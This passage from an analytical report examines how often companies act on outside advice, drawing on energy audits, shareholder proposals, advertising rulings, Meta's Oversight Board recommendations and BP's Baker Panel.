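The average recommendation had a payback of 1.29 years, but the typical plant seemed to turn down projects that took longer than about 1.2 years. For equipment that lasts ten years, that cutoff means requiring a return of about 80% a year. One possible reason for the refusals is that the auditors overestimated the savings. Anderson and Newell cite studies of other energy programmes that achieved only 50–80% of the predicted savings. But Muthulingam and colleagues cite an outside evaluation of this programme's 1997 audits that found savings in line with the predictions.

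The plants' own explanations suggest that disagreement was rare. Anderson and Newell examined the reasons plants gave for not adopting 12,147 recommendations between 1991 and 2000. The most common reason, given for 27.1% of them, was that the plant was still considering the idea. Another 5.3% were due to be implemented later. Plants said they disagreed with only 2.4%. Lack of staff, lack of cash and a high initial cost each accounted for about 7%.

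Many of these unadopted recommendations were therefore postponed, at least officially. A plant still considering a recommendation nine months later may never adopt it, but counting every such answer as a refusal understates how many recommendations are eventually adopted.

Plant size made no measurable difference, but the programme generally excludes companies with sales over $100 million or plants with 500 or more employees, so the results may not extend to large firms. The 50% figure also does not measure how much the audits changed, because some plants would have replaced old equipment anyway, and Anderson and Newell could not tell how many.

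### Why the order of a list matters

Muthulingam and colleagues found that plants were more likely to adopt recommendations near the top of a report, although a recommendation's position has no bearing on its merits. Adoption fell from over 50% for the first recommendations to around 40% for the last.

After adjusting for cost, savings, type of project and features of the plant, Muthulingam and colleagues estimated that moving a recommendation down one place lowered its chance of adoption by about one percentage point, the same effect as raising its cost by 17%. The adjustment matters because auditors may put their best ideas first. Some of the centres the researchers interviewed said they listed recommendations by savings or payback, while others followed no rule.

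That estimate could still be wrong if auditors could see that an idea was attractive in ways the database does not record. Muthulingam and colleagues therefore also predicted each recommendation's position from its place in the programme's manual and how often the centre made it, neither of which should depend on its appeal to a particular plant. Using only these predicted positions, they estimated a fall of 5.5 points per place. The method assumes that neither predictor affects adoption in any other way. This is debatable for frequency, since centres may repeat recommendations that plants tend to like. Muthulingam and colleagues thought the true effect was between one and 5.5 points.

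A simpler check is more convincing. Some reports contained two or more recommendations of nearly the same technical kind, and the one listed later cost less and saved more. Plants were still more likely to adopt the earlier one, which is hard to explain by auditors listing the better idea first.

The remaining doubt is whether some of the recommendations counted as not adopted were only delayed. A plant that intended to follow all of them might have started at the top of the list and not reached the last items by the time the auditors telephoned. Position on the list would still have influenced the plant's actions.

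Longer lists did not make plants less likely to adopt any given recommendation, but they did seem to make plants choose slightly less well, saving less than they could have for the money they spent. Plants chose better when the report listed the quickest paybacks first. These plants' savings fell 8.1% short of the most they could have achieved with the same money, compared with 11.5% for other plants. Only 207 reports used that order, so this result is less certain than the effect on single recommendations.

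A reviewer who wants one change most should probably list it first. This evidence comes from small manufacturers choosing among repairs, and the order may matter less to a large company that assigns staff to each recommendation.

### Shareholder proposals that win but do not bind

Nearly all shareholder proposals at American public companies are non-binding, because state law generally leaves decisions about running a company to its board. At Bristol-Myers Squibb, a proposal to end staggered terms for directors won a majority six years in a row without the board acting on it.

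Shareholders differ from external reviewers in that they own the company, can vote directors out, and were not appointed by the board to examine anything. But in their proposals they often ask the people in charge to give something up, as an ethics board does in its harder requests. Ending staggered terms, for example, lets shareholders replace the whole board in one year.

The main study, *Board of directors' responsiveness to shareholders* (Ertimur, Ferri and Stubben, 2010), covers 620 corporate governance proposals that won a majority of votes cast between 1997 and 2004. Boards implemented 193 of them, or 31.1%, within a year.

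| Majority-vote proposals | Implemented | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Voted on in 1997 | 5 of 31 | 16.1% |
| Voted on in 2003 | 66 of 156 | 42.3% |
| Voted on in 1997–2004, implemented within a year | 193 of 620 | 31.1% |
| The same proposals, followed over their whole life | | 50.3% |

The last two rates differ partly because some proposals return in later years. If a proposal wins three years in a row and the board adopts it after the third vote, it counts as one success in three when each year is counted separately, but as one success out of one when the proposal is counted only once.

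Boards had publicly opposed all but two of the proposals before the vote. Requests settled privately never reached a vote, so the 31.1% figure understates how often boards act on what shareholders ask for.

### What makes boards give way

Implementation became much more common after the accounting scandals at Enron and other companies. The share of proposals put to a vote that won a majority also rose, from 10.5% in 1997 to 32.5% in 2003. Boards may have implemented more proposals because they faced worse consequences for refusing, but the scandals may also have persuaded directors that the proposals were right.

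Ertimur and colleagues found that, other things being equal, boards were 10% more likely to implement a proposal with 70% of the vote than one with 55%. Boards were also more likely to act on proposals from unions, institutional investors or large shareholders, and there was some evidence that they copied similar companies. Board independence, which reformers often treat as a sign of good governance, made no detectable difference.

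These are correlations. A proposal may get 70% of the vote because it is a better idea than one that gets 55%, and a board may adopt it for the same reason. Ertimur and colleagues acknowledge that their results fit both this explanation and the one based on pressure.

Outside directors, those who are not company executives, were about one fifth less likely to leave the board when it implemented a proposal that had won a majority vote, and one third less likely when the proposal had at least 70% support. Directors who implemented proposals were also about one fifth less likely to lose seats at other companies.

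This may be punishment for refusing. PRI (2023), a network of investors, has urged its members to vote against directors who did not act on majority votes. Many investors also take voting advice from the firm ISS. *Understanding Uncontested Director Elections* (Ertimur, Ferri and Oesch, 2018) found that votes for directors at large companies closely tracked ISS's recommendations.

Yet directors who refuse advice may lose their seats because of other problems with the board. *Why do Investors Vote Against Corporate Directors?* reports that the mere presence of a governance proposal on the ballot is associated with lower support for directors, so some of the discontent may predate the refusal. The threat of losing seats is a plausible reason for boards to follow advice, but these data do not show how much of the uptake it caused.

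### Who decides whether a proposal was implemented

PRI later asked companies and the filing shareholders what had happened to 78 proposals that won majorities in 2022. Many concerned climate change or racial equity, subjects that Ertimur and colleagues had left out. The shareholders thought companies were implementing 23% in full and 14% in part. Companies said they had acted or planned to act, fully or partly, on half.

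Both figures use all 78 proposals as the denominator, including many on which nobody gave a verdict. One shareholder filed 28 of the 78 and does not check what companies do afterwards. In PRI's published table, filers gave a verdict on only 48 proposals and saw at least partial action on 29 of those (60%). Companies responded to PRI about 52 proposals and reported action on 39 (75%).

| Who judged | Share of all 78 proposals | Share of proposals with a response |
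|---|---|---|
| Shareholders who filed them | 37% | 60% (29 of 48) |
| Companies that received them | 50% | 75% (39 of 52) |

The rates in the last column are probably too high, since companies with nothing to report had less reason to answer. Those in the middle column are probably too low, because companies that did not answer are counted as not having acted. PRI ran its survey in November and December 2022, less than a year after the votes, so the figures are not comparable with those from a full year's follow-up.

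Even when both the company and the filer answered, they sometimes contradicted each other. Filers said that companies were taking no action on 19 proposals, but companies reported full or partial action on nine of these. For example, one proposal asked ExxonMobil to report on how it would fare if the world reached net-zero emissions by 2050. ExxonMobil said it had complied in full, but the filer said the company was taking no action.

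The pool of proposals also changes from year to year. Mayberry (2025) reports in *2025 U.S. Governance Post-Season Review* that far fewer shareholders submitted proposals in 2025 and that a quarter of those submitted never reached the ballot. This filtering could raise or lower the rate at which boards act on winning proposals, even if boards respond as they did before.

### Advertising rulings with a regulator in the background

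The National Advertising Division checks whether advertisements in the United States are truthful. The advertising industry set it up in 1971, and the non-profit BBB National Programs now runs it. Most cases begin with a complaint from a competitor. The division asks the advertiser for evidence and, if the evidence is too weak, recommends changing or dropping the claim. The advertiser can appeal to a review board.

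If the advertiser refuses, the division normally makes the refusal public and refers the case to a government agency, usually the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which can take legal action over deceptive advertising. The FTC decides for itself whether to act. Refusal may also encourage the competitor to sue.

BBB National Programs has for years reported compliance above 90%. People usually quote this self-reported figure without the number of cases behind it. An advertiser ends a case by stating publicly that it will comply. The organization's advertising division can ask for proof later, especially if a competitor complains that the claim is still running, but it does not routinely audit every promise. The published rate is therefore closer to a rate of accepting the advice than to a rate of verified implementation.

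An advertiser may also say during a case that it has permanently dropped a claim. The division then does not rule on the claim, but for compliance purposes it treats the advertiser as if it had agreed to a recommendation. Advertising campaigns are often short, so some of these claims would have disappeared anyway. A compliance rate based only on decided cases leaves out companies that refuse to take part.

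The division differs from an ethics board in ways that may help explain its high compliance rate. The company usually did not ask for the review, and a rival is watching to see whether it does what it promised. The request is also narrow, since changing a sentence in an advertisement can be expensive if a whole campaign depends on it, but the company can normally keep selling the product.

### Comparing the cost of complying with the cost of refusing

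| | Cost of complying | Cost of refusing | Reported uptake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy audits | Usually a net saving, by the auditors' estimates | Almost none | About 50%, including definite plans |
| Majority-vote proposals | Directors often lose power or protection | Publicity and votes against directors | 31% within a year, about 50% eventually |
| Advertising division | Loss of a claim, sometimes of a campaign | Publicity, referral to a regulator, possible lawsuit | Over 90%, largely promises |

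The advertising division has the strongest threat and the highest uptake, as we would expect from the rule for refusals. But this is weak evidence that the threat causes the higher uptake, because the three records differ in what the adviser asked for, who was asked and what counted as success. The division's rate might be noticeably lower if it counted only claims that an outsider confirmed were gone a year later.

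Energy audits show that when firms can refuse advice without penalty, they may leave much of it undone even if following it looks profitable. The textile firms behaved similarly. The threat of a penalty might not help a plant that lacked the staff to make a repair, although it might make the repair a higher priority.

The shareholder record is probably the best guide of the three to how a company will respond when an ethics board asks it to give up something valuable. Most ethics boards cannot remove a director, so companies may well act on fewer than 31% of these requests within a year. The boards' overall uptake rate could still be much higher because, unlike the shareholder sample, it would include all the requests the company was happy to grant.

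## The record of Meta's Oversight Board

Meta's Oversight Board often asks the company to give something up, as shareholders do in their proposals, but it cannot vote out directors who refuse, so it relies on publicity. The Board has published every recommendation it has made since January 2021, Meta responds to them publicly, and both track how many Meta acts on. Meta's most recent figure is 80%. The Board's figures support rates of 19%, 34%, 47% or 77%, depending on which recommendations count as acted on and which are included in the total.

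### From one post to a general rule

People who disagree with Meta's decision to remove a post or leave it up can appeal to the Board, but the Board takes very few cases. The Oversight Board's *2024 Annual Report* states that the Board received 558,235 appeals in 2024, including eight cases that Meta referred, and issued 65 decisions. That is about one decision for every 8,600 appeals.

The Oversight Board's *Case Decisions and Policy Advisory Opinions* divides the binding rulings on posts into three types. Standard decisions examine a post in depth, expedited decisions deal with urgent cases, and summary decisions deal with posts where Meta changed its mind after the Board had picked the case. In 2024 the Board issued 31 summary decisions, so in almost half of the Board's cases Meta had reversed itself before the Board ruled.

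A ruling on one post does little for the other half a million people who appealed. The Board tries to help them by attaching non-binding recommendations to its standard decisions and to its policy advisory opinions, which cover whole areas of policy. It made 48 recommendations in 2024, and Meta had 60 days to respond to each.

Some of the changes that followed the Board's advice have been large. In a case about an altered video of President Biden, the Board recommended that Meta stop removing manipulated media that broke no other rule and label it instead. Meta agreed in April 2024 and began labelling AI-made content in May. Over 29 days that October, Facebook users viewed more than 360 million labelled items. The record shows only that the change followed the advice, so Meta might have introduced labels without the Board.

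Meta has also refused major requests. In 2023 it rejected the Board's recommendation to suspend the accounts of Hun Sen, then prime minister of Cambodia, for at least six months.

### Two sets of labels

Meta gives each recommendation one label for what it intends to do and another for how far it has got. The Board ignores both and assigns its own category, based on the evidence it has seen. Neither publishes a conversion between the two systems, but their definitions suggest roughly this one:

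| Situation | Meta's labels | The Board's category |
|---|---|---|
| Meta has made the change and proved it | Implementing fully; complete | Implementation demonstrated through published information |
| Meta has made a central part of the change and proved it | Implementing in part; complete | Partial implementation demonstrated through published information |
| Meta says it has made the change, without proof | Implementing fully or in part; complete | Reported as implemented or already done, without proof |
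| Meta says it already did this, without proof | Work Meta already does; no further updates | Reported as implemented or already done, without proof |
| Meta is working on the change | Implementing fully or in part; in progress | Progress reported |
| Meta is studying whether to make the change | Assessing feasibility; in progress | Probably progress reported |
| Meta refuses after a study | No further action; no further updates | Declined after feasibility assessment |
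| Meta refuses outright | No further action; no further updates | Omitted, declined or reframed |
| Meta does something different | Possibly implementing in part | Omitted, declined or reframed |
| Meta has not answered yet | None | Awaiting first response |

Meta's labels are easy to misread. "Implementing fully" means that Meta agrees with the recommendation and has carried it out or will, so the work may not have started. "Implementing in part" means that Meta agrees with the overall aim and has done, or will do, work related to the Board's guidance. This can include a reframed recommendation.

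The Board's "partial" category is stricter but also covers a range of outcomes. Shiffman and colleagues explain that Meta must have carried out a central component of the recommendation and supplied enough data to verify it, but the change may still lack something important or differ slightly from what the Board intended.

### What the August 2025 figures come to

The Board's annual report gives the status of its recommendations as of August 18, 2025, and the change in each category since the previous report. Subtracting the changes from the 2025 figures gives the earlier figures.

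| The Board's category | Previous annual report | August 18, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Implemented in full, with proof | 45 | 60 |
| Implemented in part, with proof | 30 | 47 |
| Progress reported | 81 | 89 |
| Reported as implemented or already done, without proof | 42 | 47 |
| Declined after study | 15 | 12 |
| Declined | 32 | 34 |
| Omitted or reframed | 16 | 26 |
| Total | 261 | 315 |

To find the number of closed recommendations, subtract the 89 still in progress from the 315, which leaves 226. The rates are then:

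| Rate | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Verified in full, of all issued | 60 ÷ 315 | 19% |
| Verified in full or part, of all issued | 107 ÷ 315 | 34% |
| Verified in full or part, of closed | 107 ÷ 226 | 47% |
| Any favourable category, of all issued | 243 ÷ 315 | 77% |

The Board's headline figure is that Meta has implemented, is working on or already does 74% of 317 recommendations. In the last row of the table, these favourable categories add up to 77% of 315 recommendations. The table is missing two recommendations, perhaps because they were awaiting a first answer. That would not explain the gap between 74% and 77%, and the Board does not explain it.

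The headline figure includes 243 recommendations in favourable categories. The Board had verified 107 of these, or 44%. Another 89 were unfinished, and the remaining 47 had no proof of implementation.

Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) uses an even looser measure. It reports that the company had committed to "implementing or exploring the feasibility of implementing" 80% of 326 recommendations answered by December 31, 2025, so the figure can include recommendations that Meta has promised only to consider.

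The headline figure Meta published makes the company look responsive, and the one the Board published makes the Board look influential. The Board deserves credit for also publishing the less flattering breakdown, because nobody could calculate the 19% without it.

### More proof, but no fewer refusals

Shiffman and colleagues published a similar breakdown for December 11, 2023, when the Board had issued 242 recommendations. It had verified that Meta fully implemented 17% of them and partly implemented another 10%. Together, these made up 27% of all recommendations and 41% of closed ones. About 20 months later, those shares were 34% and 47%.

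The verified share of recommendations grew because a smaller share was in progress (28%, down from 33%) or lacked proof (15%, down from 19%). It grew even though the share that Meta had declined, omitted or reframed rose from 20% to 23%. Some of the improvement was to be expected, because Meta had had more time to finish the older recommendations.

The number of recommendations that Meta omitted or reframed has grown fastest since the previous annual report, from 16 to 26. Verified partial implementation has grown by more than half, and full implementation by a third. Meta seems increasingly to respond with something close to what the Board asked for, and the Board decides case by case whether the response is sufficient.

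The number of recommendations that Meta had declined after a feasibility study fell by three. Recommendations stay in the total once Meta has received them, so at least three must have moved to another category. Even a closed recommendation may therefore reopen, so rates calculated from closed recommendations may still change.

### The advice that is easiest to verify

Shiffman and colleagues sort recommendations into three types. Content policy recommendations would change Meta's written rules, enforcement recommendations would change how Meta applies them, and transparency recommendations would have Meta tell the public more. In December 2023, content policy accounted for 51% of the recommendations that the Board had verified in full or part, enforcement for 29% and transparency for 20%. Among those in progress, enforcement was the largest group, at 47%.

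These percentages show the makeup of each group, not success rates, but the totals allow a rough estimate of those rates. About 65 recommendations were verified and about 80 were in progress. Excluding those refused or unproved, the Board had verified about 60% of recommendations on content policy, 40% on transparency and a third on enforcement.

Anyone can check whether Meta has added a sentence to its public rulebook, but the Board needs internal data to check whether moderators apply it. Meta often hesitates to share that data for privacy and security reasons. Enforcement changes also take longer because they involve several teams and products. The verified rate therefore depends partly on how visible the requested changes are, and a board could raise its rate by asking for more rewording and fewer enforcement changes.

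Shiffman and colleagues describe several attempts to get proof. In 2021 the Board ruled on a post of indigenous art that Meta had removed as hate speech, although it commemorated children buried in unmarked graves at a Canadian residential school. The Board asked Meta to measure how accurately it handled artistic expression about human rights violations. Meta objected that experts would have to label a large sample by hand. Thirteen months after the recommendation, Meta gave the Board a measure of its overall accuracy in enforcing its hate speech rules, which it called "consistently very high". The Board could learn nothing about indigenous artists from that figure. Shiffman and colleagues attribute this outcome to the amount of work the original request required, and they conclude that moderation on this scale leaves small communities out.

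Another case concerned breast cancer posts that Meta's software had mistaken for nudity. Meta improved the software and reported that, over 30 days in 2023, it sent human reviewers 2,500 posts that it would otherwise have removed automatically. A second new tool added another 1,000. But Meta could not supply the total number of such posts removed, so outsiders could not tell how much of the problem it had fixed.

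The Board can occasionally check for itself whether Meta has followed a recommendation. It recommended that Meta allow Iranian protesters to post "marg bar Khamenei", which literally means "death to Khamenei" but is also used to mean "down with Khamenei". Meta said it had done so but provided no data. The Board's staff searched public posts through CrowdTangle, a Meta tool open to outsiders, and found nearly 30% more posts with the slogan on Instagram after the decision, but no significant change on Facebook. This is modest evidence, because protesters may have posted more for other reasons. The check also depended on CrowdTangle, which Meta later replaced.

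### Written tests of completion

In its first year, the Board recorded only whether Meta said it agreed with a recommendation. It had no way to judge whether Meta had misunderstood the recommendation or what would count as proof that Meta had carried it out. The Board created an Implementation Committee in July 2021 and hired a team to support it. It began to state in each recommendation what evidence would show that Meta had finished. It also limited each recommendation to one change and arranged to clarify its intent with Meta after publishing a decision.

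According to Shiffman and colleagues, Meta's answers then addressed the point of the recommendations more often, and fewer of them failed the Board's standard for a comprehensive answer. This is plausible, but it is weak evidence for the effect of the written tests alone. The Board made several changes at about the same time, both sides were gaining experience, and the paper gives no before-and-after figures. Shiffman and colleagues were also Board staff assessing their employer's methods. The Board still rated 53% of Meta's first answers only "somewhat comprehensive" because they did not include a timeline.

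Meta also does not have to pass the tests the Board writes for judging whether it has followed a recommendation. The clearest example comes from a group of cases about the slogan "From the River to the Sea", in which the Board asked for prompt access to the Meta Content Library, CrowdTangle's replacement. Meta, citing privacy, withheld the list of former CrowdTangle users that would have shown how many gained access within three weeks.

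Meta was at first assessing whether the request was feasible. In the appendix to its report on the second half of 2025, it changed the label to "implementing in part" and marked the work complete.

Privacy is a reasonable objection to handing over names, but a weaker reason for leaving out the percentage admitted within three weeks, which would identify nobody. Without that figure, the Board cannot tell whether the delay it complained about has shrunk.

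The same appendix has three similar examples:

- The Board asked Meta to make the Library as useful as CrowdTangle. The test was a survey in which at least 75% of a representative sample of users said they could reasonably carry on their research. Meta cited conversations with users and a public log of changes to the Library, but no survey.
- The Board asked for research on whether Meta's penalties deterred accounts that repeatedly spread misinformation. Meta was to give the results to the Board and publish a summary. It described policy updates and internal work instead.
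- The Board asked for a separate section in Meta's enforcement report on governments' requests to remove health misinformation. Meta pointed to its existing reports on other kinds of requests.

These four are the only transparency recommendations with a written test that Meta marked complete in that half-year, and its update did not show that it had passed any of the tests. Meta labeled all four as partial, so it did not claim to have done everything the Board wanted. It may have done better on the 17 other completed recommendations listed in the appendix, which are mostly about rules and enforcement.

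The tests did not change what Meta did in these cases, but they let anyone see that Meta fell short, since the Board asked for a survey and Meta supplied a log of changes. Readers must open the appendix to make this comparison, because Meta's main public table leaves out the tests for the two CrowdTangle recommendations and shows only "Complete".

### Meta's answers since 2024

Meta's public table, last updated on August 7, 2026, gives the date of each answer and Meta's current labels. Sorting the rows by year produces these counts:

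| Year of answer | Answers | In full | In part | Assessing | Already done | Refused | Marked complete |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 47 | 21 | 17 | 5 | 0 | 4 | 27 |
| 2025 | 36 | 6 | 6 | 21 | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| 2026, to August 7 | 24 | 4 | 11 | 3 | 4 | 2 | 3 |

In the first seven months of 2026, Meta accepted 15 of 24 recommendations (63%) in full or in part. It had marked three (13%) as complete, but a low completion rate is normal for answers this recent. None of these figures involves any check by the Board.

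The acceptance rate is close to that of Meta's first response to the Board. In *Facebook's Response to the Oversight Board's First Set of Recommendations*, Clegg (2021) promised action on 11 of the first 17 recommendations, or 65%. Meta responded similarly to the consultancy BSR, which made 21 recommendations after examining how Meta had treated content about Israel and Palestine. Meta (2025) reports that in September 2022 it committed to ten in full and four in part (67% together), agreed to assess six more, and declined one. Meta's 80% headline figure also includes feasibility studies, and the equivalent figure for BSR's recommendations would be 95%.

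Meta seems to have treated the advice it answered in 2025 differently from the advice it answered in 2024 or 2026. In August 2026 it was still assessing 21 of the 36 recommendations it had answered in 2025 (58%), at least eight months after first answering them. Recommendations answered in 2024 have had longer to move past assessment, but those answered in 2026 have had less time, and only three of them are still being assessed.

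Some assessments last much longer. In its review of cross-check, a Meta programme that gives extra review to posts by selected users, the Board recommended protecting users who matter for human rights separately from users who matter to Meta's business. Meta responded in March 2023 and was still assessing feasibility more than three years later. While a recommendation is under assessment, it does not count as a refusal, and uptake rates based on closed recommendations exclude it.

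Meta's labels can also lag behind its actions. The Board asked Meta to stop presuming that the Arabic word "shaheed", often translated as "martyr", breaks the rules whenever it refers to someone Meta has designated as dangerous. The Board's annual report lists this among the changes Meta has made, but Meta's table still listed the central recommendation as in progress a year later.

Another weakness of counting rows is that Meta sometimes splits one recommendation across several rows. In June 2023 it answered the Board's opinion on COVID-19 misinformation in 23 rows and refused ten of them, or 43%. But the first six rows are parts of one recommendation, to reassess each of the 80 false claims that Meta was then removing. Counting those six as one leaves 18 recommendations, of which Meta refused five, or 28%.

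Most of the recommendations Meta refused would have required more than a change in wording. Meta declined to mark publicly which politicians and business partners cross-check protects, to commission a study of how its news feed amplifies health misinformation, and to let a different fact-checker hear users' appeals. It usually accepts requests to define a term or add an example to its rules. This fits the rule that companies refuse advice when they expect following it to hurt them more than refusing would. But nobody has estimated how much following each recommendation would hurt Meta, so the pattern is only an impression.

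### The January 2025 overhaul

In January 2025 Meta loosened several of its content rules. The Star's *Meta’s oversight board rebukes company over policy overhaul* (2025) reports that Meta dropped restrictions on calling gay people mentally ill and on describing women as household objects or property. It also stopped scanning proactively for less severe violations and reserved its automated systems for content such as terrorism, child sexual exploitation and fraud. Mark Zuckerberg said earlier efforts had led to "too many mistakes and too much censorship", but the company gave no examples or error rates.

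The Board criticized the overhaul that April and made 17 recommendations. Meta's table does not group them, but it contains exactly 17 answers dated June 20, 2025, about 60 days later, on matching subjects. In August 2026 their status was:

- Meta was implementing three in full and two in part.
- It was assessing ten.
- It had refused two.

Meta had accepted five of the 17 recommendations, or 29%. It had marked only one as complete, a request to add a racial slur to its list for Poland, and described even that one as partial. The two it refused concerned when attacks on a group count as attacks on all its members, and when Meta must activate its crisis plan.

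In three of the recommendations still under assessment, the Board asked Meta to identify how the new rules might harm LGBTQIA+ people, immigrants and people in what the Board calls global majority regions, to reduce those risks, and to report back every six months. Two updates would have been due by the summer of 2026. The Board also recommended removing the word "transgenderism" from the hateful conduct policy, which would take minutes if Meta agreed. Meta has been studying the feasibility for more than a year, which suggests that the obstacle is not technical.

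As Meta words its 80% headline figure, 15 of these 17 recommendations (88%) would count as favourable. A figure counted this way can include both a change that millions of users see every day and a request that Meta has not substantively answered for over a year.

The overhaul is only one case, and it may be an extreme one. The Board gave its advice three months after Meta had publicly committed itself to the opposite course, when reversing the changes would have been most embarrassing. But the case is the closest in the record to an ethics board asking a company to reconsider a major strategic decision.

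### What supporters and critics can point to

The Board's supporters argue that its recommendations have improved the service for enormous numbers of people. Its annual report gives several examples:

- Users who break certain rules for the first time can now avoid a penalty by completing a short lesson. In three months of early 2025, nearly 3 million began the lesson and most finished it.
- Meta works with a network of outside groups that report dangerous content. It resolved 81% of their cases within five days in the second quarter of 2024, up from 69% two years earlier, while receiving four times as much material.
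- After Meta relaxed its rule on "shaheed", the Board's data team found 19.5% more daily posts containing the word among posts with over 50,000 views.

The lesson is the best of these three examples, because the Board had proposed it in its first policy advisory opinion and users can see it. The other two are comparisons over time with no control group. Meta could have handled reports faster because of extra staff it would have hired anyway, and events in the Middle East surely affect how often people write "shaheed".

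Supporters also stress that Meta submits to scrutiny other companies avoid. Carozza, a co-chair of the Board, adds in *Meta Reaffirms Commitment To Oversight Board With Additional Funding* that the Board keeps human judgement involved as Meta automates more of its moderation. Most of the published praise comes from the Board or from Meta. Turner (2026), writing for Meta in *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board*, calls the Board "an industry-leading model of independent oversight".

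The public record supports the point about scrutiny. It shows refusals, reframed requests and unmet tests in more detail than Meta's press releases do. Much of this section's criticism of Meta relies on documents that Meta published because the Board exists.

Critics can reply that exposure has not been enough. The Board sees a tiny fraction of disputes, depends on Meta for most of its data, and had little effect on the overhaul, Meta's most consequential policy change of recent years. Board members have voiced some of these concerns. Dawn's *Facebook board admits frustrations in oversight work* covers a report on the Board's first five years, in which the Board claimed gains in transparency and accountability but acknowledged frustrations.

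A harsher criticism is that the Board makes Meta look accountable without requiring it to change much, as Meyer and Rowan's account of ceremonial structures would predict. The number of unfinished assessments and partial completions fits that view. The 60 recommendations implemented in full, with proof, fit it less well, unless nearly all of them were trivial, and at least one, the labelling of AI-made content, was not. The Board also still criticises Meta openly. According to Combs (2026), in *Oversight board blasts Meta for removing content linked to 'No Kings' movement*, it attacked Meta in October 2026 for taking down posts about American protests and a Brazilian election, and Meta blamed technical faults for the removals.

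### Who pays for the Board

Meta funds the Board through an irrevocable trust, so it cannot take back money it has paid in. In 2024, Meta added $30 million, which the Board said would cover its operations through 2027. The Board cut its budget in 2024.

The trust protects the Board between payments, but Meta decides whether to make the next one. Platformer's *Meta has discussed ending funding to the Oversight Board*, citing unnamed sources, reports that Meta cut the Board's funding significantly in 2026, signalled further cuts for 2027 and 2028, and told members that it might stop paying after 2028. Staff expected another round of layoffs, and Meta was also sending the Board fewer cases and policy questions.

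On May 28, 2026, the Board announced that Meta had committed enough additional money to keep it running through 2028. Reuters' *Meta commits extra funding to oversight board until 2028* (2026) notes that the Board did not disclose the amount. The announcement and Platformer's report could both be accurate, because Meta could extend funding by a year while reducing each year's budget. According to Carozza, Meta also renewed its commitment to refer difficult cases and answer recommendations publicly.

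Unlike the factories in Gujarat, Meta does not choose a new reviewer every year, and nothing in the record shows the Board softening its advice to protect its income. But a smaller budget could still weaken its oversight, because verifying enforcement changes takes analysts, negotiation with Meta and months of follow-up. If the Board loses the staff who do this, more recommendations may end up in the category of work that Meta reports without proof. Meta's 80% figure would not fall, since it does not depend on proof.

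Meta and the Board were negotiating a compromise when Platformer published its article. One possibility was a complete break, after which the trust would set up a new body to do similar work for other technology platforms. That body would first have to persuade those companies to respond to its recommendations, as Meta has agreed to do from the start.

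## Safety panels and scientific committees

When Meta refuses the Oversight Board's advice, it mainly risks bad publicity. If an oil company or a drug maker ignores a safety reviewer, people may die, and regulators or prosecutors may step in afterwards. The advice of some committees in these industries is followed about nine times in ten or more. These committees answer one yes-or-no question at a time, about a decision that someone has to make anyway. BP promised to adopt a safety panel's whole list of reforms, and whether it did so is much harder to establish.

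### BP and the Baker Panel

On March 23, 2005, an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, killed 15 workers and injured 180 people. The US Chemical Safety Board (CSB), a federal agency that investigates chemical accidents but cannot fine companies or order changes, urgently recommended that BP set up an independent panel. BP formed and funded one. The panel's 11 members found "material deficiencies" in the safety of BP's five US refineries and made ten recommendations, according to CSB's *U.S. Chemical Safety Board Concludes Organizational and Safety Deficiencies at All Levels*.

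James Baker, a former US secretary of state, chaired the BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007), which studied *process safety*, the prevention of fires, explosions and toxic leaks from industrial equipment. This differs from preventing falls and cuts, and a refinery can improve at one while getting worse at the other. The panel's report began with the words "Process safety accidents can be prevented."

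Many of the recommendations were broad. The panel wanted BP to strengthen accountability for process safety at every level of management. Processing Magazine's *BP Acts on Advice of Safety Review Panel* reprints several others, including calls for an "effective system" to audit the refineries and for work with unions, agencies and other companies on shared safety indicators. These would include leading indicators, which give early warning (overdue inspections, for example), and lagging indicators, such as the number of leaks. The panel also asked BP's board to hire an independent monitor to report to it annually on progress for at least five years.

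When the panel published its ten recommendations in January 2007, BP said it would adopt them all, according to Convenience Store News' *Panel Finds Dangerous Conditions at BP's U.S. Refineries*. That is an acceptance rate of ten out of ten by BP's own statement, but an implementation rate would be much harder to define. BP could set up an auditing system within a year, but nobody could tell for some time whether it was effective, and strengthening accountability has no clear point of completion.

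### Who checked BP's progress

In May 2007 BP's board appointed L. Duane Wilson to monitor progress. PI Process Instrumentation's *BP Names Ind. Expert to Review Safety Systems* (2007) notes that Wilson had been one of the panel's 11 members. He therefore knew what the panel had meant by each request, so it would have been harder for BP to satisfy him with something different. But BP's board had chosen him and received his reports, so he was less independent of the company than a regulator's inspector would have been.

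The CSB made its own recommendations to BP's board in March 2007. It closed one of them in May 2016 with the label "Acceptable Alternative Action". According to the CSB's *Status Change Summary* (2016), BP had by then added several directors with relevant expertise and set up regular monitoring of process safety by a board committee and senior managers. An independent refinery expert was also advising the committee.

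The CSB, not BP, decided that this reframed recommendation was an acceptable alternative, so it is better evidence of real change than Meta's "complete" label.

In September 2010 the campaign group Food & Water Watch said that BP had faced $87.4 million in penalties for allegedly failing to make safety improvements required by a settlement after the explosion (Global Issues, *BP Report on Oil Spill Disaster Met with Scepticism*, 2010). The settlement was binding and separate from the panel's advice, so the penalties do not show that BP neglected any of the ten recommendations. If the allegation was correct, though, BP had fallen behind even on changes it was legally required to make.

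### What closing every item would show

In April 2010, during the five-year monitoring period, a well that BP was drilling in the Gulf of Mexico blew out. The explosions and fire on the Deepwater Horizon rig killed 11 people and seriously injured 17. About four million barrels of oil and gas escaped, according to CSB's *Board Action Report Notation Item 2025 56* (2025).

The Baker Panel had examined refineries, not offshore drilling, so BP could have carried out all ten of the panel's recommendations without changing anything on the Deepwater Horizon rig. The accident there is therefore poor evidence about whether BP followed the panel's advice, but it does show that hazards outside a panel's scope can remain even if a company carries out every recommendation.

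BP then investigated the accident itself. BP's *Deepwater Horizon Accident Investigation Report* analyses four failures:

- The barriers meant to seal the well failed or were never properly in place.
- Oil and gas entered the well without the crew noticing, and the crew lost control of it.
- The oil and gas ignited.
- The blowout preventer, a set of emergency valves on the seabed, did not seal the well.

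Global Issues counted 25 recommendations in the report, on subjects such as pressure tests, cement tests, rig audits and staff competence. Because BP's own team wrote them, they are not external advice. They are narrower than the Baker Panel's, so it should be easier to tell when BP has completed each one. The report also has a section on work the investigators could not do, and its recommendations can't address causes that nobody could examine.

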